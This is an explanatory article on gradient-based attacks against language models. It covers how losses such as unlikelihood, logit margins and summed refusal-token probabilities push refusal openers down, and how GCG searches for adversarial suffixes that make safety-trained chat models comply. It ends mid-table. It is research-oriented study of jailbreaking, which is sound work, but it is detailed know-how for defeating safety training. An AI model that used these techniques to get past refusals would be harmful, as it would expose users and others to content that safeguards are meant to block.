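# Gradient-based attacks on language model output probabilities and refusal

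## What is an attack on a language model's output probabilities?

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. An attack on its output probabilities is a search for input text that makes an output of the attacker's choice more or less likely. The search is gradient-based if it uses derivatives of the model's calculations to choose which changes to the text to try. Researchers run such searches partly to learn how a model behaves on the worst input anyone can find. The best-known application concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but an input that makes the words of a refusal improbable may lead the model to comply.

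### From tokens to the probability of a response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands or more. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might have a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a reply, the software picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the result. It can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or always take the most likely token (greedy decoding).

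Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up as a row in a table. Looking up the row is equivalent to multiplying a "one-hot" vector by the table. This vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a one in the token's place and zeros everywhere else. Writing the lookup as a multiplication lets an attacker take derivatives with respect to the choice of token.

The layers of the network transform the embeddings, and at the end the model puts out one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

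p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only "tea", "coffee" and "water", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the probabilities must add up to one, changing one of them changes at least one other. If a change to the input lowers the logit of "tea" from 2 to 0 and leaves the other logits the same, the probability of "coffee" rises to 58%.

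The probability of a longer response follows from the same numbers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write it as a product in which each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the response tokens before it. For a prompt x and a response of three tokens:

p(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

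If a response has three tokens, and their probabilities given the prompt and the tokens before them are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. For a response of a hundred tokens, the product is usually tiny even when the text is natural, so researchers work with its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

An attacker can compute this quantity for any target sequence, meaning the output tokens whose probability the attack tries to change, without having the model generate text. The attacker places the target tokens after the prompt, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each. This suits gradient-based attacks because the log-probability of a fixed sequence varies smoothly with the model's internal numbers, whereas picking the likeliest token is a jump with no useful derivative. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) point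 out in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* that if a target sequence has a probability above one half, each of its tokens must too, so greedy decoding must produce exactly that sequence. They found that it often does so at much lower probabilities.

### Chat templates, safety training and refusal

A chat model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation explains that a chat template wraps each message in control tokens that mark who is speaking. For many models, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model then continues the text. The markers vary by model and can differ even between two chat models that share the same base model. Developers usually put a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before the user's messages.

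The chat template limits which tokens the attacker controls. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) stress in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that users control only the content of their own messages. The marker that opens the assistant's turn separates the attacker's last token from the model's first, so the attacker can't choose the tokens immediately before the output. Earlier work often let the attacker control every token up to the output, which makes the attack much easier.

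After pretraining, a language model only continues text in the style of its training data and does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on human preferences between responses. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Kolter (2023) says in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that the fine-tuning data include some harmful requests followed by an apology and a refusal, and that the model generalises from these to harmful requests in general. Kolter, a co-author of the paper by Zou and colleagues, adds that this works well in normal use but leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place.

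A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its training taught it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, which required no gradients and no access beyond a chat window. In one that Carlini and colleagues recall, the user posed as a researcher who studied the harms of language models and needed examples of what a model should not say.

A gradient-based attack requires white-box access, which *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes as complete knowledge of the model. In practice, the attacker has the weights on their own machine and can run the calculation backwards as well as forwards. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface sends text and gets text back. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) showed that they can still search for adversarial prompts by generating outputs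 from a candidate prompt, scoring them, and using a gradient-free method to propose the next candidate. This search is slow, and scoring one prompt on five outputs could take several minutes. Closed models also change without announcement, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position*, so an experimenter may not be able to repeat a result from a few months earlier.

### Gradients with respect to the input

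During training, the software computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training consists mostly of repeatedly adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The loss depends on the input as well as the weights. So one can freeze the weights and run the same backward calculation to get a derivative for each number in the input rather than for each weight. Nudging the input along those derivatives changes the model's output.

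This kind of attack was first worked out on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a classifier give it a chosen wrong label. They found changes too faint to see, and in one set of examples a network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise is far less effective. A classifier of handwritten digits got every adversarial image wrong, but it still got about half right when they added so much random noise that people could hardly read the digits.

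Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to one step. Write J(θ, x, y) for the training loss with weights θ, input x and correct label y. Their method adds to the image

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

so that every pixel value moves by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Their explanation of why this works is mostly arithmetic. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, all these small pushes line up and shift the output by ε·m·n. For a picture with 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per value, the shift is about 10, which is enormous on the scale of logits. Random pushes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen.

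An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a token such as "tea" by a small amount, because tokens are discrete. The gradient with respect to the embeddings or the one-hot vectors gives a direction of improvement, but a small step in that direction lands on a mixture that corresponds to no token. The attacker could follow the gradient through embedding space and then convert the result to the nearest real tokens, but Kolter reports that this tends to fail because the good points in that space are far from any real token. Trying every input is also infeasible, since twenty free positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allow roughly 10⁹⁰ inputs.

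Swapping words can also change a text's meaning, unlike adding faint noise to a picture. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' example, changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer. When they allowed only swaps that kept the meaning, one or two swaps fooled a word-level sentiment classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Jailbreaks are easier in this respect because, as Rando and colleagues observe, the model should not produce the harmful output for any input, so the attacker need not stay close to an original text. They still rate optimisation over text as very inefficient, close to random search, and say that people often find stronger attacks by hand.

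### Making an output more likely, or less likely

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes two possible aims for an attack on an image classifier. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label and lowers the loss on it, which makes that label more probable. In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss on the correct label and accepts any label that replaces it. The untargeted aim is clear for an image classifier because every other label is wrong.

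It is much less clear what a language model will do when an attack lowers a token's probability. In the example of the three drinks, "tea" started at 67%. One input might produce logits of 0, 2 and 0 for "tea", "coffee" and "water", and another might produce 0, 0 and 2. Both cut "tea" to about 11%, but the first makes the model write "coffee" 79% of the time and the second makes it write "water" just as often. A loss that depends only on the probability of "tea" has the same value for both. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of possible replacements, each of which can begin many different responses. If the suppressed token is the first word of a refusal, the model might answer, but it might also refuse in other words, change the subject or write gibberish.

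A target specifies the text that should appear, but not what comes after it. Suppose an attacker wants an answer to a question and tries to raise the probability that the response begins with "Sure". Zou and colleagues warn that the added text could do this by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke, which would leave the question unanswered. They therefore used a longer target that also repeats the request. Having a target makes raising an output's probability better specified than lowering it, but in both cases the loss is only a proxy for what the attacker wants.

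### Text optimisers before GCG

Ebrahimi and colleagues made gradients usable on text by using them to estimate the effect of swapping one letter for another. Their method, HotFlip, attacked classifiers that read text letter by letter. The gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors has an entry for every letter at every position, and the entry for a new letter minus the entry for the current one estimates how much the swap would raise the loss. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to rank every possible swap, whereas testing the swaps directly takes a forward pass for each. In a news item about Soweto's 100th birthday, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from "World" at 57% to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. When allowed to change up to a tenth of the characters, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when the wrong answer had to reach 90% confidence.

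Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) then used the same estimate in *AutoPrompt*, which was not about attacks. To find out what models had learned in pretraining, they searched for "trigger" tokens that, when added to the input, would make a model fill in a blank correctly. (They built on earlier work on universal adversarial triggers, short token sequences that cause the same error on many inputs.) They used the gradient to shortlist replacements for one trigger token, ran the model on each candidate to get the true probability, and kept the best. On film reviews, RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model, reached 91% accuracy with this method, against 85% with a prompt written by hand. The winning triggers were a string of unrelated words.

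*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced GBDA, a method that optimises a probability distribution over tokens at each position instead of a single text. ARCA, from Jones and colleagues, was probably the strongest text optimiser by March 2023. It refined the shortlist-and-check procedure and could, for example, find prompts that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completed with the name of a particular US senator.

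In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried ARCA and GBDA on chat models. The goal was to make the model produce a given toxic phrase of one to three tokens, and the attacker could alter up to 30 tokens. With those tokens placed after the user's question, the success rates were:

| Model | Training | ARCA | GBDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | neither chat nor safety training | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | chat training only | 61% | 10% |
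| Vicuna | chat and safety training | 8% | 1% |

When the altered tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training, and 6% of the time on Vicuna. This suggests that the results in the table, which seem to show that safety training works, reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence.

Carlini and colleagues tested this by giving the optimisers problems that they knew had solutions. They took fragments of Wikipedia after which GPT-2 nearly always writes the same token, and used brute force to find a short preceding text that made it write a different, very rare token instead. For instance, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but if the preceding text has just opened a bracket, it may close the bracket instead. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6%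 and 9.5%. The test used only GPT-2, because brute force on larger models required too much computation, but GPT-2 was also the easiest of the three models to attack, so there is little reason to think the optimisers would have done better on the others.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked several models that accept pictures along with text. They adjusted the pixels by ordinary gradient descent to make a toxic response likely, and succeeded every time. The pixels reach the language model as embeddings, so embeddings that defeat the training exist. They conjectured that a better text optimiser would find real tokens that do the same. The next month, Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, published such an optimiser, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

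## How does a loss function push a chosen token's probability down?

An attacker can use several different loss functions to lower a chosen token's probability. They differ in when their gradients are large and when they shrink, and this affects which tokens replace the suppressed one.

### Raising a token with cross-entropy

The usual loss for making a token more likely is cross-entropy, which developers also minimise in training. For a target token t it is the negative log-probability, and writing out the softmax splits it into two terms:

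−log p(t) = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term has derivative −1 with respect to zₜ and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just p(i). Adding them gives

- for the target's own logit: p(t) − 1
- for any other logit: p(i)

Gradient descent moves against these derivatives, so it raises the target's logit at a rate of 1 − p(t) and lowers each other token's logit at a rate equal to that token's probability. In the three-drink example, where "tea", "coffee" and "water" had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, an attacker who wants "coffee" raises its logit at a rate of 0.76 and lowers the logits of "tea" and "water" at rates of 0.67 and 0.09.

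Attackers can't set each logit separately, because any change to the input moves all of them at once. For image classifiers, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use the chain rule to write the gradient of the loss with respect to the input as a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual logits. The weights are the derivatives of the loss with respect to each logit, given above, and they determine how much each logit affects which input change is chosen.

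The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the target token becomes more probable. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), which is about images, reports that the gradient nearly vanishes once the target's logit leads its competitors by about 6. When the target has several tokens, this mostly helps, because the gradient then comes from the positions that aren't yet nearly certain.

### Two ways to lower a token

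A straightforward way to make a token t less likely is to minimise log p(t), which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign flipped. The derivative of log p(t) is 1 − p(t) with respect to the token's own logit and −p(i) with respect to the logit of each other token i.

This loss has a small gradient when the attacker most needs a large one. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its logit is only 0.01. The loss also has no lower bound. It is −6.9 when the token's probability is one in a thousand and −13.8 when it is one in a million, and by then the gradient is almost 1. The search can therefore lower the loss as much by making a negligible token a thousand times rarer as by making real progress elsewhere. This is a problem when the attacker adds another term to the loss, such as cross-entropy on a positive target, which can't fall below zero. In *Don't Say No*,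 Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) give this unbounded decrease as their reason for not simply negating cross-entropy in DSN, an attack that suppresses refusals.

Croce and Hein encountered the weak gradient in practice. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct label, which is the same as minimising its log-probability. On one classifier of small colour pictures, the correct label's probability was so close to 1 that the computer rounded almost every entry of the gradient to zero. The attack failed, and the classifier looked robust. Croce and Hein then divided all the logits by a constant, which restored the gradient without changing the ranking of the labels or the classifier's decisions, and the attack started to work.

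The unlikelihood loss avoids both problems. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, define it for a token with probability p as

−log(1 − p)

The loss −log(1 − p) falls to its minimum of zero as p, the unwanted token's probability, goes to zero. The derivative of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p), and the derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1 / (1 − p). Multiplying the two gives a gradient of p on that logit. For any other token i, the same steps give −p · p(i) / (1 − p). The push on the unwanted token is therefore strong while the token is likely and fades as its probability approaches zero.

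A third option is to minimise the token's probability p itself rather than a logarithm. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies this loss for training a model's weights. The loss's gradient with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 0 or 1.

| Probability of the token | Gradient of log p | Gradient of unlikelihood loss | Gradient of p |
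| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Zhu and colleagues consider the small gradient near p = 1 an advantage, because a wrong answer contains plenty of ordinary grammar that training should not change. But the small gradient also makes it harder for an attacker to lower the probability of a confident refusal.

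Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. With greedy decoding, 43% of the four-word sequences in their model's text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Training with an unlikelihood loss on words that had already appeared cut this to 27%, and adding a version of the loss that worked on the model's own generated text cut it to 5%. This training changes the model's weights, while an attacker changes the input, but the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are the same.

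These losses depend on the logits only through p, so by the chain rule their gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. For example, multiplying the gradient of log p by p / (1 − p) gives the gradient of the unlikelihood loss. Switching between the losses doesn't help an attacker who wants to suppress one token at one position and uses the loss only to rank candidate inputs. The choice does matter when the length of the gradient sets the step size. It also matters when the attacker adds up losses for several tokens, positions or aims, because the gradient lengths then determine which loss dominates.

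### Logit differences and margins

A comparison between two tokens is simpler than the probability of either. The softmax divides every exponential by the same sum, so the sum cancels in a ratio:

log( p(i) / p(j) ) = log( exp(zᵢ) / exp(zⱼ) ) = zᵢ − zⱼ

The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The logit for "tea" is one higher than the logit for "coffee", so "tea" is e¹ ≈ 2.72 times as likely, regardless of the other tokens in the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

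The loss zᵢ − zⱼ has a gradient of 1 with respect to zᵢ and −1 with respect to zⱼ, however likely the tokens are. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend this logit difference as a measurement for much the same reason. Activation patching copies internal activations from one run into another to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability, but always changes the logit difference by 2.

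Log-probability is similarly insensitive near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a rise from 99% to 99.9999%, which changes the log-probability by only 0.01. The log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), changes by 9.2. It is the sum of the two losses with opposite weaknesses, log p and −log(1 − p), and its gradient with respect to the token's logit is (1 − p) + p = 1. Minimising the log-odds therefore pushes the logit down equally strongly at every probability, though this loss has no lower bound.

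A loss that compares the unwanted token with one fixed rival has an obvious gap, since some other token may be the real competitor. The margin loss compares it with whichever other token currently has the highest logit. It comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, who used it to make image classifiers output a chosen label t:

max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

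The inner maximum selects the competing token with the highest logit. Until the target leads that competitor by κ, minimizing the loss pushes the target's logit up and the competitor's down, with a gradient of magnitude 1 on each. Once the lead reaches κ, the loss is flat and its gradient is zero. To lower a token's probability instead, the attacker reverses the difference, so that the loss falls until some other token leads the unwanted one by κ.

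Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses by how much a picture of a handwritten digit had to change before the classifier gave it a randomly chosen wrong label. With their preferred optimisation method, the logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, with average changes of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. The same margin formula applied to probabilities instead of logits succeeded only 44% of the time. They blamed uneven gradients. For one of the losses, the gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one, so no single weighting could balance the loss against the penalty for changing the picture.

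Later comparisons found a smaller gap. Across 43 image classifiers that others had trained to resist attacks, Croce and Hein's best standard attack left an average of 54.8% of pictures correctly classified with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence against which the margin loss had succeeded 32% of the time and cross-entropy only 8.5%. The attack code had used the full gradient instead of only its sign, as is usual, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. Cross-entropy gradients vary in size by several orders of magnitude, while margin gradients vary by at most one. Much of the margin loss's advantage there came from step size, which matters less for a search that tests whole tokens.

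The margin loss concerns a token's rank rather than its probability. If the target token's logit is at least 5 higher than every other token's, greedy decoding always picks it. But in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, if all the other logits were exactly 5 lower, the target's probability would be under half a percent, and sampling would almost never produce it. Real distributions are much more concentrated, but an attacker who expects the model to sample has reason to check the probability too.

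### Where the probability goes

Suppose a chat model's first token can only be "I", "Sorry", "The" or "Sure", with logits of 6, 4, 2 and 1. In this example, "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals, "Sure" begins agreement, and "The" could begin anything. The exponentials of the logits are about 403.4, 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 468.1. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities in the first row of the table. The other rows show how the probabilities change when someone edits the logits by hand.

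| Change to the logits | "I" | "Sorry" | "The" | "Sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.862 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| "I" down by 5 | 0.040 | 0.810 | 0.110 | 0.040 |
| "I" and "Sorry" down by 5 | 0.206 | 0.028 | 0.560 | 0.206 |
| "Sure" up by 5 | 0.464 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.464 |
| "I" and "Sorry" down by 5, "Sure" up by 3 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.114 | 0.839 |

Lowering the logit of "I" by 5 removes 95% of its probability, which looks like a success if the loss depends only on "I". But the model still opens with a refusal 85% of the time, down from 98%, because "Sorry" is now the most likely first token. The edit doesn't change the other three logits, so by the logit-difference identity, the ratios between those tokens' probabilities stay the same, and "Sorry" remains twenty times as likely as "Sure". All three probabilities grow by a factor of about 6.9, so "Sorry" gains the most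 because it was already the largest of the three.

The logit gap, meaning the highest refusal-token logit minus the highest affirmative-token logit, describes this better than the probability of "I" does. It starts at 6 − 1 = 5 and falls only to 4 − 1 = 3, since "Sorry" is now the leading refusal token. (Researchers have since measured this gap in real chat models.)

Yet the difference can shrink either because one token falls or because the other rises. Lowering "I" by 5 or raising "Sure" by 5 makes the two tokens equally likely, but at 4% each in the first case and 46% each in the second. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and advise checking the individual log-probabilities too. They add that any intervention that damages the model, and so makes its predictions more uniform, will improve the difference, because the unwanted answer started with the highest probability. An input full of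 nonsense could likewise lower the probability of a refusal without making a useful answer more likely.

Unlike the hand edits in the table, gradient descent on the logits changes the alternatives' probabilities relative to one another. By the derivatives above, it raises each alternative's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the leading alternative gains on the others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and proves that the most likely remaining output always gains probability. The effect is stronger when the suppressed token was already unlikely. For the original four tokens, one descent step of size 1 on the log-probability of "Sorry" lowers that token's logit by 0.88, raises that of "I" by 0.86, and barely changes the other two. "Sorry" falls from 11.7% to 2.3%, but "I" climbs from 86% to 97%. "Sure" drops from 0.6% to 0.3%,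 so an attacker who suppressed this refusal word would have made agreement half as likely.

That result is about training, in which the model's weights change, but the arithmetic is the same wherever one follows the gradient in logit space. The effect can also be useful. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model for mathematics, by penalising wrong answers without rewarding right ones. Its accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% reached by a method that used both. The freed probability went to answers that already had relatively high probability, and many of those were correct. When a model with safety training refuses, its most probable alternatives are usually other refusals, so penalising one refusal tends to make the others more likely.

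Training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one not, is supposed to widen the gap between their probabilities. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that when the two responses are very similar, the probability of the preferred one can fall along with that of the other, and the probability mass can move to responses with the opposite meaning. As a result, training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests sometimes made it refuse less.

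The four-token example also simplifies by changing one logit while the others stay fixed, which an input cannot do. A new token in the prompt might lower the logits of both "I" and "Sorry" because both fit an apologetic context, or it might lower "I" and raise "Sorry". The loss and the softmax determine where probability goes for a given change in the logits, but the possible changes depend on the network, and an attacker can find them only by trying inputs.

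### Suppressing a set of tokens

One remedy is to suppress all the likely refusal openers at once. In *Alignment Is Not Sufficient*, Yin, Ding and Liu (2023) did this for the chat version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They found that the model's two most likely first tokens after their prompts were a line break and "I", and optimised the input to lower the probability of both.

The effect of the loss depends heavily on how the attacker combines the tokens. One option is to minimise the sum log p("I") + log p("Sorry"). In the four-token example, the derivative of this sum with respect to the logit of "I" is 1 − 2 × 0.862 = −0.72, so descent raises the logit of "I", the most likely refusal token. This happens because minimising log p("Sorry") raises that logit more than minimising log p("I") lowers it.

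Adding two unlikelihood losses together causes the opposite problem. The derivative is now 0.75 for "I" and −0.61 for "Sorry", so descent lowers "I" and raises "Sorry" until "I" is low enough for the derivative for "Sorry" to turn positive. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises unlikelihood training because whether it lowers a token's probability depends on which other tokens it penalises at the same time, and because it can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

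Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm works better. If P is the total probability of all the unwanted tokens, the loss −log(1 − P) has a derivative of p(i) for each token i in the set and −P · p(j) / (1 − P) for each token j outside it. In the example, the derivatives are 0.86 for "I" and 0.12 for "Sorry", so the loss accounts for both tokens and descent lowers both. Summing over a set also helps cover near-duplicates in the vocabulary, such as the same word with and without a capital letter. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of how to locate the parts of a model responsible for a task, reports a summed probability alongside the logit difference because neighbouring vocabulary entries can take up probability that a comparison of two single tokens would miss.

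Even an attacker who suppresses every refusal opener doesn't control what replaces them. In the third row of the table, suppressing "I" and "Sorry" makes "The" the most likely opening, at 56%, and the sentence it begins may still turn into a refusal. The last row also raises a positive target, "Sure", by only 3, which brings its probability to 84%.

Welleck and colleagues always paired the two. Their full loss at each position is

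−log p(target) − α · log(1 − p(unwanted))

where α sets the weight of the suppression. In the combined gradient, the push on every token that is neither target nor unwanted is −p(i) · (1 − α · p / (1 − p)), with p the probability of the unwanted token. With α = 1 this changes sign at p = 0.5. While the unwanted token holds more than half of the probability, descent raises all the others along with the target. Once it drops below half, only the target rises. The bystanders help to break the unwanted token's dominance and then lose ground to the target, which is about what an attacker would want.

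Pairing also has drawbacks. The attacker must choose α and a particular target wording, and an input that does well on one term may do badly on the other.

### From one token to a whole response

Attackers usually sum the cross-entropy over the tokens of a target sequence, which gives the negative log-probability of the whole sequence. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) uses this sum as its main loss. Many implementations instead divide the sum by the number of tokens. This doesn't change how inputs rank for a single target, but it changes the balance with any other term in the loss and keeps a long target from outweighing a short one when the attacker optimises for several at once.

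Neither the sum nor the average of the token losses distinguishes one very unlikely token from several moderately likely ones. Suppose the target has ten tokens. With one input, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine 0.99. With a second input, it gives all ten 0.6. The average loss is 0.47 for the first input and 0.51 for the second, so a search that minimizes the loss picks the first. But greedy decoding from the first input gets the first token wrong, and the other nine probabilities no longer apply because they were conditional on that token being right. Greedy decoding from the second input produces the entire target, since each token has more than half of the probability. Zhou and colleagues observed the same mismatch among real suffixes, where the one with the lowest average loss was not the one that worked on the most requests.

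A simple correction is to give early tokens more weight. Zhou and colleagues decrease the weight along a cosine curve from the first token onwards. Cakar and colleagues multiply the first token's loss by 5 in a version of their attack that uses a margin loss with κ = 5 at every position. Multiplying the first token's cross-entropy by 5 in the ten-token example changes the averages to 2.31 and 0.72, and the search now selects the input that works.

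Suppressing a sequence is harder to specify than producing one. A sequence occurs only if all its tokens appear, so making any one of them unlikely is enough to lower its probability. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I", "am" and "sorry", with conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Minimising the log-probability of the phrase gives gradients of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 on the three logits at their own positions. The strongest push is on "sorry", and if it succeeds, the model may write "I am afraid" or "I am unable" instead. Unlikelihood losses on the separate tokens give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, so they push hardest on "I" and "am", which also penalises "I am happy to help".

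Pushing a word's probability down at one position doesn't necessarily keep it from appearing at another. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) attacked translation and summarisation systems, and one of its attacks aimed for an output that shared no words with the original output. The attack used a margin loss that pushed the original word at each position below the best alternative there, summed over all positions. Because this loss compares words only at matching positions, an output that merely shifted the original sentence one place to the right could satisfy it.

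Cheng and colleagues' other attack aimed to make a chosen keyword appear anywhere in the output. In their example, changing the German "hilft" (helps) to "verhaftet" (arrests) makes a policeman arrest protesters instead of helping them. They computed the margin loss for the keyword at every position and kept only the smallest value, because the keyword needs to appear only once and the smallest value marks the position where it is closest to appearing. With several keywords, they blocked positions that one had already taken to keep two from landing on the same position.

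To keep a phrase out of the whole response, the loss has to cover every position, because a single appearance is a failure. Zhou and colleagues sum unlikelihood losses over a list of refusal phrases and over every position in the response where each phrase would fit.

The probability of a phrase at the tenth token depends on the nine tokens before it, so the attacker has to assume some response text to compute it. If the assumed text is the positive target, the loss measures how likely a refusal is after the model has begun to comply, which may be a poor measure of how likely one is in the reply it would actually give. The attacker can instead let the model generate a response and penalise the unwanted phrases where they occur, as Welleck and colleagues did with repeated phrases in their sequence-level training. Generation is slow, and each change to the input can alter the response and move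 the phrases.

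## How do gradients guide a search over discrete tokens?

An attacker can use a loss function to score any input text, but still has to choose which texts to score. Changing one token in a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 different texts if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, and scoring each one requires running the model. The attacker can use the gradient to guess, with little compute, which changes will help. Search methods differ mainly in how they use and check these guesses.

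### One step of GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method of Zou and colleagues, works on a user's request followed by an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that the attacker optimises. The suffix can start as anything, such as a row of exclamation marks. In a harmless illustration, the request could be "Recommend a hot drink" and the target sequence "Sure, here is a hot drink". The loss is the negative log-probability of the target sequence, which later work calls the token-forcing loss. Each step of the search goes as follows:

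1. Run the model forwards and backwards once on the current text, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector at each suffix position. This gives one number for every vocabulary token at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative numbers. These are the tokens that should lower the loss most, if the gradient is a good guide.
3. Build a batch of candidate texts. Each is a copy of the current text in which a random token from the shortlist replaces the token at one random position.
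4. Run the model forwards on every candidate and compute its actual loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new current text.

Zou and colleagues used 20 suffix positions, k = 256, a batch of 512 and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the work is:

| | Per step | Over 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible single swaps | 640,000 | 320 million |
| Swaps on the shortlist | 5,120 | 2.56 million |
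| Swaps tested exactly | 512 | 256,000 |
| Gradient computations | 1 | 500 |

At each step, GCG tests a tenth of its shortlist, which is about 26 swaps per position and less than a thousandth of all possible swaps. Testing these swaps takes nearly all the compute. Computing the gradient takes about as much as two of the 512 tests, yet it rules out more than 99% of possible swaps.

The algorithm compares the candidates only with one another, so the best one replaces the current text even if its loss is higher. This sometimes gets the search out of a dead end, but the attacker has to keep a separate record of the best text so far.

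### Why the guess needs checking

The gradient describes what happens when the input changes by a tiny amount, and swapping a token is not a tiny change. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, write out the approximation that GCG relies on. If e is the embedding of the current token at some position and eᵥ the embedding of a candidate token v, then

L(eᵥ) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (eᵥ − e)

The dot product multiplies the gradient and the difference between the embeddings entry by entry and sums the results. Only the term ∇L(e) · eᵥ depends on the candidate token v, and step 1 computes this term. Ranking tokens by it therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the predicted change in the loss.

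An example with embeddings of only two numbers shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose the current token sits at (0, 0) and the loss at any point (x, y) is (x − 1)² + (y − 0.5)². The loss is 1.25 at the current token and falls to zero at (1, 0.5). The gradient at the current token is (−2, −1), so the predicted change for a token at (x, y) is −2x − y. The vocabulary offers four replacements:

| Candidate | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
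| --- | --- | --- | --- |
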